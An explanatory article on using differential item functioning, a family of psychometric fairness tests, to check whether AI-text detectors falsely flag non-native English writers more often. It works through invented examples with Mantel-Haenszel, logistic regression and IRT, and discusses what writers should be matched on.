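# Differential item functioning as a fairness test for AI-text detectors and non-native English writers

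## AI-text detectors, the reported gap, and the question DIF asks

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, rather than a person, wrote a text. Teachers and testing programmes use detectors to check work that people submit as their own. Since 2023 researchers have reported that some detectors wrongly flag people writing in English as a second language more often than native speakers, though others using different detectors and essays found no such gap. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a family of statistical methods that test makers use to find exam questions on which two groups perform differently even when their members are equally good at the subject. The complaint about detectors closely resembles the one that gave rise to DIF, which raises the question of whether the same methods fit.

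### Scores, thresholds and flags

A detector takes in a text and returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The user or the company that sells the detector sets a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing by mistake. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, and it can change a great deal with the detector, the threshold, or the collection of texts.

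Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors, at their default settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Almost all of that writing predates ChatGPT, so they could treat every flag as an error. On the unedited manuscripts, the false positive rate was 0.0 per cent for Binoculars, 25.2 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT and 100 per cent for Log-rank. The Log-rank figure probably reflects a default threshold that does not suit academic prose. Such a threshold can also make group comparisons misleading, because a detector that flags everybody would show no gap between native and non-native writers.

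### Perplexity and the three families of detector

Many detectors rely in some way on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Suppose a model is given "We went to the" and assigns the next three words, "beach last summer", probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The product of the inverses is 8 × 4 × 2 = 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of that, 4, because there are three words. A perplexity of 4 means that the words were on average as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. If the last word had been "Lent" instead of "summer", with a probability of 1/250, the product would be 8,000 and the perplexity 20.

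Language models write largely by choosing likely words, so low perplexity is some evidence of machine text. However, any text that appeared many times in a model's training data should also have low perplexity. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) notes that several detectors flagged the Constitution of the United States. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it, and a sentence with high perplexity under an old, small model may have low perplexity under a newer one.

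Park and colleagues sort detectors into three families. The simplest compute statistics directly from word probabilities. One of these, GLTR, uses a language model to rank the possible next words at each position in the text from most to least likely, then records the rank of the word the writer actually used. A text made almost entirely of highly ranked words looks machine-written.

The next family of detectors compares likelihoods. Researchers call these detectors "zero-shot" because they aren't trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. DetectGPT makes slightly altered versions of a text and checks how much less likely they are than the original under a language model. The reasoning, according to *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), is that generated text tends to sit near a local peak of likelihood, so most small changes make it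 less likely. Human writing shows this pattern less. Binoculars uses two language models. According to *Modeling the Attack* (2025), it divides the text's perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how unlikely the second model's predictions are under the first. An unusual topic tends to raise both numbers, so the division partly corrects for it.

The last family is trained classifiers. Developers collect and label human and AI texts, then train a program to tell them apart. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes two ways to do this. Developers can compute chosen features of each essay and feed them to a standard statistical model, or they can further train an existing language model such as RoBERTa on the raw text. The second method is usually a little more accurate on essays like those in the training set, but its results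 are hard to explain and its accuracy can fall sharply on new essay prompts or genres.

The families of detectors overlap. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) groups statistical and zero-shot detectors together, and the classifiers that Hao trains on graduate-admissions essays use only the perplexities of the whole essay and of its sentences. A trained classifier can therefore share the weaknesses of perplexity. Training can also add new ones. Park and colleagues suggest that a classifier may learn to treat features common in non-native writing as signs of AI authorship, without anyone intending it.

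In watermarking, the developer of a language model builds a hidden statistical pattern into its output, and a matching program looks for that pattern. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes the method as free of the bias problem because the test does not depend on the style of the text. But watermarking works only on models whose developers take part, and Hao notes that modest paraphrasing can erase the pattern.

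### The reported gap and the cost of a false flag

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) began the debate. The researchers ran seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on essays from a Chinese forum for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays and very few of the American ones. The researchers suspected that the TOEFL essays had low perplexity because they used a narrower range of words and constructions.

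A missed AI essay harms the institution because, as Hao points out, test scores lose their meaning if they no longer reflect the examinee's own thinking and language. But that harm is spread over thousands of scores, and the institution will usually see more work from the same student. A false flag falls on one person, who may face a charge of cheating. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) treats the uneven distribution of such errors as a matter of due process as well as fairness.

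A writer accused of using AI is also in a worse position than one accused of copying. Older plagiarism software matches a submission against a database, so anyone can compare the two passages. An essay flagged by an AI-text detector usually has no source to check, so the writer has to show how it was written. Hao recommends keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session as further evidence, but these help only if somebody kept them. Even at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a university that screens 50,000 human-written essays a year will wrongly flag 500 of them, and most of those errors may fall on one group of students.

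### Where DIF comes from

Test makers faced a similar complaint in the 1960s. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by universities and other bodies that took federal money, and by all but the smallest employers. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how the tests used in admissions and hiring almost immediately drew public scrutiny. In Illinois, a state examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of unequal backgrounds. On appeal, the state's supreme court found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair. In 1969, the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests.

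Researchers responded by trying to define bias mathematically. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), called a test biased against a group if its predictions of the group members' later results were consistently too high or too low. Others proposed rival definitions, several of which can be satisfied at the same time only in special cases. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative criteria for whole tests mostly stopped after 1976.

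Research on single questions was more successful. In 1968 Cleary and Thomas Hilton examined whether test takers' race and socioeconomic level interacted with particular questions, which testing professionals call items. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman gave the definition behind DIF, that an item is unbiased if people of the same ability in the area being measured have the same probability of answering it correctly, regardless of their group. This approach appealed partly because an analyst could compare one question with the score on the test around it, without needing later grades or job records. DIF analysis is now a standard part of building large American tests, including the SAT and the GRE, as Suk and Han note in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023).

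### Impact and DIF in one test question

Take a question from a school mathematics exam: "A coupon takes 20 per cent off a $50 jacket. What does the jacket cost with the coupon?" Suppose 62 per cent of native English speakers answer correctly, compared with 48 per cent of pupils still learning English. Testing specialists call this raw 14-point difference "impact". In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs uses the same two percentages, for male and female pupils, to explain that a raw difference cannot show whether a question is biased. The invented figures below, which give the percentage of pupils who answer correctly, show why.

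| Group | Strong at maths | Weak at maths | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers (80% of them strong at maths) | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| English learners, if only 45% are strong at maths | 70% | 30% | 48% |
| English learners, if 80% are strong but the wording trips them up | 56% | 16% | 48% |

If the second row describes the learners, they do as well on the question as native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. They do worse as a group because fewer of them have mastered the mathematics, perhaps because they have had less teaching. That may well be unjust, but rewriting the question will not fix it. If the third row describes them, they do worse than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics, perhaps because some of them do not know the word "coupon", and the question shows DIF. *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning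 for English Language Learners* (Martiniello, 2009) examines this kind of cause, complex language in word problems that has nothing to do with the mathematics.

The learners here are the focal group, which the analyst suspects is at a disadvantage, and native speakers are the reference group. Mathematical ability is the matching variable, meaning that the analyst compares the answers of members of the two groups who have equal ability. Nobody can observe ability directly, so test makers usually match people on their total test score. The fundamental problem, as Briggs calls it, is that if every question on the test is biased against the focal group, the total score is biased too, and matching on it cannot separate bias from impact.

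When a question shows DIF, somebody still has to judge whether the cause of the difference is part of what the test is for. Zieky (2003), in *DIF Primer*, a plain-language guide from ETS, gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses, because every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair on a test of general knowledge, even though the DIF statistic could be the same.

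### What "equal" means when the measure is authorship

In a DIF test of a detector, the detector takes the place of the exam question and the flag takes the place of the answer. Non-native writers are the focal group and native writers are the reference group. It is harder to find a counterpart to mathematical ability.

In 2018 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning. Five years later Suk and Han proposed one, called differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). An algorithm shows DAF if its decisions differ by group among people with the same value of a "fair attribute", meaning a justifiable basis for the decision. Testing for DAF therefore requires choosing a fair attribute first. This is easy in Suk and Han's example, an algorithm that advises schools on which children should repeat a year, where the attribute could be the child's academic progress.

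An exam measures ability, which comes in degrees and can really differ between groups. A detector is meant to measure authorship, and two students who each wrote their own essay are equal in that. On this view, there can be no impact among human writers, and any gap in their false positive rates is DIF. Yet a detector works from the text alone, and the two students' texts may differ in vocabulary, length or topic. An analyst could reasonably match the students on English proficiency, and the gap might then shrink or vanish, just as the gap on the coupon question vanishes when the second row of the table is the true one. A test maker who got that result could keep the coupon question, because the exam is meant to measure mathematics. The same result would not clear a detector in the same way, because a detector is not meant to measure English proficiency.

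## How DIF is calculated

Whatever an analyst decides to match writers on, the calculation that follows is much the same. Psychometricians write the level of the matching variable as θ (theta). Let Y = 1 stand for the response under study, which is a correct answer if the item is an exam question and a flag if it is a detector. In notation close to that of Suk and Han, the item shows DIF if

Pr(Y = 1 | θ, focal group) ≠ Pr(Y = 1 | θ, reference group)

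The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the probability of the response for members of one group at that level of θ. An item is free of DIF only if the two probabilities are equal at every level.

Some methods use an observed quantity, such as a test score, as θ and compare people with the same value. Others treat θ as unobserved and estimate it with a statistical model.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

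Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for research on the causes of disease, where people exposed to a risk often differ in age from people who are not. Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of ETS applied it to test questions in the 1980s.

Suppose 1,000 native and 1,000 non-native English writers each write an essay without help from AI. Graders sort the essays into three quality bands. A detector then checks all the essays, and every flag is a false positive. The figures here are invented.

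| Quality of essay | Native writers flagged | Non-native writers flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 (10%) | 108 of 600 (18%) | 1.98 |
| Middle | 15 of 300 (5%) | 27 of 300 (9%) | 1.88 |
| High | 12 of 600 (2%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 2.04 |
| All essays | 37 of 1,000 (3.7%) | 139 of 1,000 (13.9%) | 4.20 |

The odds of a flag are the number of flagged essays divided by the number of unflagged ones. Across all essays, the odds are 139/861 for non-native writers and 37/963 for native writers. Dividing the first by the second gives a crude odds ratio of about 4.2. However, 600 of the non-native essays are in the lowest band, compared with 100 of the native ones, and the detector flags essays in that band more often in both groups.

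To allow for this, the analyst makes a separate two-by-two table for each band, which statisticians call a stratum. This is the table for the lowest one:

| Low-quality essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native writers | A = 108 | B = 492 |
| Native writers | C = 10 | D = 90 |

The odds ratio within the band is (A × D) / (B × C), which is 9,720 / 4,920, or 1.98. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one common odds ratio. With N as the number of essays in a band, the formula is

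common odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) ÷ sum of (B × C / N)

For the three bands, the top sum is 13.886 + 12.825 + 3.360 = 30.07, and the bottom sum is 7.029 + 6.825 + 1.646 = 15.50. Dividing the first by the second gives a common odds ratio of 1.94. Among essays of similar quality, the odds of being flagged are nearly twice as high for non-native writers as for native writers. The crude odds ratio was more than four.

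A significance test shows whether chance could easily have produced the difference. If the detector treated the two groups alike within each band, native writers would receive 51.6 of the flags on average, but they received 37. The formula Suk and Han give converts this shortfall into a chi-squared statistic of about 8.3, which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level because it is above 3.84. Suk and Han use the same test for DAF, with an algorithm's decision in place of the answer.

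ETS has a second procedure, standardisation, that gives the result in percentage points, which are easier to picture than odds ratios. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain that ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardisation to describe it. The analyst calculates how many non-native writers the detector would have flagged at the native rate for each band. That is 10 per cent of 600, 5 per cent of 300 and 2 per cent of 100, or 77 in all. The detector actually flagged 139, so 62 flags, or 6.2 percentage points, remain after matching. The total gap between the groups was 102 flags, and the other 40 reflect the larger share of non-native essays in the lower bands.

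### The ETS size classes

ETS reports the size of DIF on the scale it uses for question difficulty. The analyst converts the common odds ratio to this scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by 2.35. An odds ratio of 1 becomes 0, and odds ratios of 2 and 1/2 become numbers of equal size with opposite signs. For exam questions, ETS sets the sign so that a negative value means the question was harder for the focal group. The essay example uses a simpler convention, in which a positive value means more flags for non-native writers. The logarithm of 1.94 is 0.663, and 2.35 times that is 1.56.

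ETS then sorts items into three classes. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* (Tristán, 2006) gives the rule in logits, the units of the logarithm before it is multiplied. Converted to the ETS scale, the rule is as follows.

| Class | Rule | Odds ratio at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Does not meet the rule for B or C | |
| B, slight to moderate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but not C | 1.53 |
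| C, moderate to large | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 | 1.89 |

Sizes in this table are absolute values, so an item can reach class C by favouring either group. According to Briggs, test makers may use class A items freely and class B items with caution, but should drop class C items unless content experts can justify them.

The detector's value of 1.56 is large enough for class C, but class C also requires a value significantly greater than 1. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is about 0.53, so the estimate would have to reach about 1.87 to meet that requirement. The detector falls in class B instead because its value is significantly different from 0, at almost three standard errors away. The tables in Briggs's tutorial leave out the significance tests and would put the same detector in class C. Four times as many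 essays with the same flag rates would halve the standard error, and the detector would then be in class C under the full rule too.

Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the full rule often misses items with DIF, even in large samples. This is partly because, if an item's true value is exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates will fall below 1.5 by chance, however many people take the test.

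The classes also mean something different for a detector than for an exam question. On a question that half of the reference group answers correctly, an odds ratio of 1.53, the border between A and B, is a difference between 50 and about 60 per cent. If a detector flags 1 per cent of native writers, the same odds ratio means that it flags about 1.5 per cent of non-native writers, and a university might reasonably not consider about 50 per cent more false accusations negligible.

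### Logistic regression and nonuniform DIF

Mantel-Haenszel needs the matching variable in bands, and it summarises all of them in a single odds ratio. Logistic regression can use a continuous score, and it can test whether the group difference changes along that score. If π is the probability of the response, the equation is

ln(π / (1 − π)) = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. G is 1 for members of the focal group and 0 for the reference group. β1 describes how the response depends on the matching variable, θ, and this dependence is legitimate on an exam. The group term, β2, shifts the log-odds for the focal group, and the interaction term, β3, lets that shift grow or shrink as θ rises. If β2 and β3 are both 0, the item has no DIF.

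Analysts usually fit the equation three times, first with θ alone, then with the group term added, and then with the interaction added. If the group term improves the fit by more than chance would, that is evidence of uniform DIF, a constant group difference. If the interaction improves it further, that is evidence of nonuniform DIF, whatever the value of β2. In the essay example, with the three bands entered as categories and no interaction, β2 is about 0.66, the logarithm of 1.94, so the two methods agree.

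Briggs runs both methods on a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On question 20, 16 per cent of the girls and 28 per cent of the boys answered correctly. Adding the group term improved the model's fit far more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.00002), while adding the interaction made almost no difference (p = 0.96), so the question shows uniform DIF against the girls. Boys also did better on question 8, by 7.6 percentage points, but the Mantel-Haenszel test found no significant difference between girls and boys with similar total scores.

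A different hypothetical detector is tested on 1,000 essays from each group at each of two levels of quality. Among the weaker essays, it flags 10 per cent of those by non-native writers and 5 per cent of those by native writers. Among the stronger essays, these figures are reversed. The two differences cancel, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, as it would be for a perfectly fair detector. Logistic regression would find a strong interaction between language group and essay quality. An analyst who reported only that ratio would miss that weaker non-native writers are flagged at twice the rate of their native peers.

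Nonuniform DIF need not involve a reversal. Suk and Han apply the term to any change in the odds ratio with θ, although Briggs reserves it for reversals. Whether a difference counts as uniform also depends on the scale. In the first essay example, the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 percentage points in the lowest band to 2 in the highest, but the odds ratio stays close to 2, so a DIF analyst would call the difference uniform. A dean deciding whose essays to check might care more about the gap in percentage points.

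Logistic regression with a continuous score also assumes that the log-odds change linearly with θ. If the true relationship is curved and the two groups have very different scores, the group term can capture some of the curvature and be mistaken for DIF. Native and non-native writers often differ widely in English proficiency, so an analyst should check for linearity before trusting the group coefficient.

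### Methods that estimate ability

Item response theory (IRT) models the probability of a correct answer as a function of an ability that nobody observes directly. Each question has its own curve, in one common version

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker people, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. To look for DIF, the analyst estimates a curve for each group and measures the area between them, or compares their parameters. A difference in b alone moves one curve sideways and produces uniform DIF. In one of Briggs's illustrations, b is 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. With the sharpness he chose and no guessing, people of average ability then have a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly in the reference group and a 28 per cent chance in the focal group. A difference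 in a makes the curves cross, so that the question favours the focal group at one end of the scale and the reference group at the other.

IRT makes better use of the answers than a total score does, since it can give more weight to questions that separate people well. But ability has no natural zero, so software usually sets the average to 0. If an analyst fits the model to each group separately, both averages become 0, even if one group is really half a unit more able. That half unit then appears as a difference in the difficulty of the questions, which looks like DIF. The analyst has to put both groups on a common scale first, usually by using questions believed to be free of DIF. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, criticises several studies that skipped this step.

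SIBTEST (simultaneous item bias test) is based on the idea that most tests measure more than they are meant to. For example, a mathematics test with word problems also tests reading. William Stout and his colleagues built the method to test such questions in bundles, which can reveal an effect too small to see in each question alone. It suits an analyst who wants to test an explanation they already have in mind, although Zumbo points out that any DIF method can be used this way.

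Residual-based DIF fits one IRT model to everyone, so there are not two scales to align. The analyst then calculates each person's residual, which is the actual response minus the probability the model predicted. If the model gives an essay a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, the residual is 0.9 if the detector flags it and −0.1 if not. A difference between the groups' average residuals is evidence of uniform DIF. When the groups' curves cross, positive and negative residuals can cancel, so the method also compares the average squared residuals, and a third statistic combines the two comparisons. Suk and Han also adapt this method for algorithms.

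All the IRT methods need several responses from each person to estimate ability, but a detector gives only one verdict on an essay. An analyst could treat a dozen detectors as separate test questions, but θ would then measure whatever the detectors have in common, which might be the weakness under investigation.

A detector's underlying score holds more information than the flag. *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning* (Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs, 2009) describes a method for exam answers that earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. It tests for a group difference at each step up the scale, and it would also apply to a detector that sorts essays into "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" AI. A difference at every step suggests a cause that affects the whole task, while a difference at only one step narrows the search for a cause to that step. Tests that combine the steps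 into a single number can miss differences that run in opposite directions. In an extreme case the paper cites, an ordinary DIF test detected the problem less than 5 per cent of the time, and the step-by-step test detected it 85 per cent of the time.

### Purifying the matching score

Matching on a total score works badly if the score includes unfair questions. Suppose six questions on a 40-question mathematics test have difficult wording, and because of them an English learner who knows enough mathematics to score 30 scores only 26. The analyst will compare this learner with native speakers who also score 26 but are weaker at mathematics. On the six wordy questions, the learner's disadvantage will look smaller than it is. On the other 34, the learner will do better than the native speakers, so fair questions may appear biased in the learner's favour.

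Purification, which ETS calls refinement, is the usual remedy. The analyst tests every question using the full score, recalculates the score without the questions that show DIF, and tests every question again with the new score. The IRT program lordif, which Briggs describes, keeps the suspect questions but gives them separate curves for each group, and repeats the cycle until two rounds in a row identify the same questions.

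Purification does not always help. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF*, simulated tests under 40 combinations of sample size, ability and DIF. When all the DIF ran in one direction, purified scores generally gave better results. When some questions favoured one group and some the other, the effects on the total score cancelled and the unpurified score usually did better. They recommend purifying when the pattern of DIF is unknown, because unnecessary purification does little harm, while skipping it when it is needed can do a lot.

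Purification is not possible in the essay example, because the matching variable is a single grade and the analyst has no items to drop. If the graders marked non-native writers down for slips that have little to do with quality, the lowest band would contain some good non-native essays alongside poor native ones. Recalculating with the same grades would not reveal this, so the analyst would need other graders or another measure of quality.

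### Rare flags and large samples

A good detector rarely flags human writing, which makes DIF hard to detect. Suppose a detector flags 5 of 500 essays by native writers and 10 of 500 essays of the same quality by non-native writers. The odds ratio is 2.02, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to about 6. The detector could therefore be harsher on native writers, or non-native writers could have six times the odds of being flagged.

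The imprecision comes from the small number of flags. The variance of the log odds ratio is roughly 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D, where A to D are the four cell counts, and here the two flag counts, 10 and 5, contribute nearly all of it. If 50 per cent of one group and 67 per cent of the other answer an exam question correctly, the odds ratio is almost the same, but none of the four counts is small. A researcher would need about 130 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference on the exam question, and about 2,300 per group to have the same chance with the detector.

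Matching makes the shortage of flags worse because it spreads them over several bands. In the three-band example, the highest band has only 16 flags among 700 essays. A band with no flags adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel-Haenszel formula, and if a detector flags no human writing at all, the odds ratio is undefined. This happened with Binoculars on the unedited manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested. A study that finds "no significant DIF" in a detector should therefore report how many flags it had and how wide the confidence interval was.

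In very large samples, even very small differences can be statistically significant. Tristán looked for differences between men and women on a 21-question test taken by 21,820 people. He found significant differences on 20 questions, though some were very small. When he repeated the analysis on 250 women and 250 men from the same data, only 5 questions showed significant differences. He proposes recalculating the standard errors as if every sample had 100 people, which makes results from different studies easier to compare but discards the precision of a large sample. The ETS rule instead requires DIF to reach a minimum size as well as be statistically significant. In Briggs's mathematics test, eight of the 31 questions show statistically significant DIF, but only three have DIF large enough for class B.

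A detector company could easily have samples much larger than Tristán's. If it tested 500,000 human-written essays from each group and found false positive rates of 1.00 per cent for native writers and 1.05 per cent for non-native writers, the difference would be statistically significant but would measure only 0.12 on the ETS scale. It would also mean 250 more false flags for non-native writers, so the company ought to publish the counts along with the ETS class.

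Testing many items also produces false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, found in simulations that features such as test length and question difficulty did not make Mantel-Haenszel falsely flag DIF more often than expected by chance. Chance alone still produces some false alarms, so when an analysis flags only about 5 per cent of the questions, a sizeable share of those may be fine. Similarly, a researcher who tested 13 fair detectors at the 5 per cent level would have about a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one "biased" detector, if the tests were independent. Stricter thresholds reduce these errors but miss more real DIF.

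### From a DIF result to a review

Test makers do not treat DIF alone as proof that a question is biased. Briggs calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias, and Penfield and colleagues count it as evidence of bias only when combined with evidence about its cause. Once the statistics have flagged a question, people who know the subject read it and try to work out why the groups differ. If the cause is part of what the test is supposed to measure, as with the breast cancer question for nurses, the question can stay.

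Reviewers often fail to find a cause for DIF. Zumbo quotes William Angoff, who wrote in 1993 that test developers at ETS could not explain why "some perfectly reasonable items have large DIF values". Zumbo also warns that nearly all DIF studies are observational. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be native or non-native speakers, and the two groups may differ in schooling, age or the essay topics they chose. Matching on quality in the three-band example removes differences in quality but not these others, so the matched odds ratio of 1.94 does not show that being a non-native writer caused the extra flags.

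Analysts can make the review more productive by predicting the cause of DIF in advance. Louis Roussos and William Stout proposed that analysts use existing research to predict which questions will show DIF, and against whom, and then test the prediction. For example, an analyst might predict that a detector will flag non-native writers more often on essays with a narrow vocabulary but not on others. If the data supported this prediction, the reviewers would have a specific explanation to investigate.

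Reviewers of a detector would have a harder job than reviewers of an exam. An expert can read a mathematics question and notice the word "coupon", but a detector has no question wording to read. Its reviewers have to compare the essays it flagged with similar essays it passed, then change one feature of an essay at a time to see whether the result changes. Until they have done this, class B or C is only a reason to investigate the detector. Class A does not show that the detector is fair, because, as Briggs notes, a test can be unfair even when none of its questions shows DIF.

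## What must be equal before two writers are compared

A DIF analysis will run with any matching variable, and the same flags can show strong DIF with one variable and none with another. Suk and Han's version of DIF for algorithms, differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), requires the analyst to state and defend the choice of matching variable.

### A decision, a fair attribute and a group

DAF applies the DIF formula to an algorithm's decision, with a "fair attribute" in place of ability. This attribute can combine several variables, which Suk and Han want researchers to choose using their knowledge of the subject. When that knowledge is limited, they allow researchers to choose statistically, for example by taking the variables that most improve a model's accuracy. That would be risky with a detector, because the variable that best predicts a flag is probably whatever the detector measures,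 which may be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

DAF is closely related to conditional statistical parity, an earlier criterion from computer science that requires equal decision rates across groups once certain "legitimate" factors are held fixed. If those factors are the same as the fair attribute, an algorithm meets conditional statistical parity exactly when it has no DAF. DAF adds the distinction between uniform and nonuniform differences. Plain statistical parity requires equal rates overall, without holding any factors fixed.

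Separation, also called equalized odds, holds the true outcome (Y) fixed instead:

Pr(D = 1 | Y, focal group) = Pr(D = 1 | Y, reference group)

For a detector, Y is 1 if an AI model wrote the text and 0 if a person did. Separation therefore requires equal false positive rates on human writing and equal success in catching AI writing. Suk and Han note that the DAF methods can test for separation if Y replaces W. The argument over what to match writers on is therefore partly about which fairness criterion a detector should meet. Another criterion, sufficiency, requires flags to be correct equally often in both groups, which also depends on how many people in each group submit AI text. In general, no algorithm can satisfy all these criteria at once.

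### The school retention example

Suk and Han demonstrated DAF on an algorithm that recommends which children should repeat kindergarten. Their data covered 11,532 pupils from a national American study that began in autumn 1998. They trained a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the school would hold each child back. Its inputs were 60 facts about the child, including gender, race, ethnicity and poverty status.

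For the fair attribute, they combined six kindergarten-year scores in reading, mathematics and general knowledge into one. Schools hold back few children, so a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability of being held back would select very few. They tried six thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.50.

The share of children recommended for retention differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every threshold, so the algorithm never met statistical parity. Once Suk and Han matched the children on achievement, the result depended on the threshold. At 0.40 and below, the tests mostly detected differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), much of it nonuniform, although the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression detected none for poverty. Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF.

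That conclusion may be too generous. A higher threshold leaves fewer children recommended for retention, which makes DAF harder to detect, just as rare flags do. A detector company that raised its threshold until the DIF was no longer significant could likewise wrongly conclude that it had removed the DIF.

The choice of fair attribute also matters. Schools hold children back for immaturity as well as for slow academic progress, but the attribute contains only test scores. If boys and girls with the same scores differ in maturity, some of the DAF by gender could reflect a reason schools consider legitimate. Suk and Han treat DAF, like DIF, only as a reason to investigate.

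For detectors there are four serious candidates for the matching variable, and they lead to different verdicts on the same flags.

### Authorship

If authorship is all that must be equal, people who wrote their own essays are already matched, and any raw gap between groups in their false positive rates violates separation. In the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example, the full gap of 10.2 percentage points would then be unfair, and the 6.2 points that remained after matching on essay quality would understate it.

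This position fits the situation of the person accused. If a student facing a misconduct panel wrote the essay, that is a complete defence, whatever the essay's quality.

A weakness of matching on authorship alone is that it compares whatever texts the researcher happened to collect. If the native essays are long course papers and the non-native essays are short exam answers, the gap in false-flag rates mixes the effect of the writers with the effect of the tasks. The false flags are still real errors, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if both groups sat the same exam.

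Authorship can also be a matter of degree. A student might draft an essay in Spanish and have a program translate it, or accept dozens of suggested rewordings. If non-native writers do this more often than native writers, some flags that a researcher counts as false will be partly right. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by using texts written before ChatGPT or under supervision.

### Writing quality and English proficiency

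Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of low-quality essays, 5 per cent of middling ones and 2 per cent of good ones, regardless of who wrote them. These rates are invented, and the numbers of essays in each band come from the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example.

| Quality of essay | Native writers flagged | Non-native writers flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 1 |
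| Middle | 15 of 300 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 1 |
| High | 12 of 600 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1 |
| All essays | 37 of 1,000 (3.7%) | 77 of 1,000 (7.7%) | 2.17 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, so the detector has no DIF when essays are matched on quality. Non-native writers are still falsely flagged more than twice as often, at 77 per thousand compared with 37. The extra 40 are entirely due to a larger share of non-native essays being in the lowest quality band.

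There is a good case for reporting the odds ratio of 1, because matching on quality shows that this detector treats equally good essays alike, which the raw gap hides. A native writer whose essay is in the lowest band runs the same 10 per cent risk as a non-native one. Since the people at risk are weak writers, a university that exempted international students from screening would leave weak native writers exposed and exempt some strong non-native writers who were at little risk.

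Whether the odds ratio also shows that the detector is fair is a separate question. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses a well-known case with the same arithmetic. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. After adjustment for department, women had a slightly higher chance of admission than men. The paper calls choice of department a "resolving variable", meaning one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory.

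Essay quality is hard to accept as a resolving variable for a detector. Stiff competition for places can justify rejecting an applicant, and poor writing can justify a low mark, but poor writing doesn't justify accusing somebody of cheating. Matching on quality can therefore explain why the 77 non-native writers, who all wrote their own essays, receive more false flags, but it doesn't justify those flags.

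Matching writers on English proficiency, as measured by a language test, raises the same objection and a practical one. Native speakers seldom take tests such as the TOEFL, so the two groups often have no common scale. Even with a common scale, there may be almost no native adults near the bottom. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, assume that both groups have members at each level of the matching variable. Where one group has none, a regression still produces a coefficient, but it does so by extrapolating from writers at other levels.

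### Length and task

Some differences between texts come from the assignment. A 150-word answer gives a detector less evidence than a 2,000-word paper, and a narrow exam prompt may lead everyone to use the same phrases. Liang and colleagues' two sets of essays, for example, differed in task and in the writers' ages as well as in their first language. Matching on task rules out the assignment as an explanation for different detector results. In principle, it does so without removing any effect of the writer's language, because a teacher or examiner set the task. The best way to match is to have both groups answer the same prompts under the same conditions.

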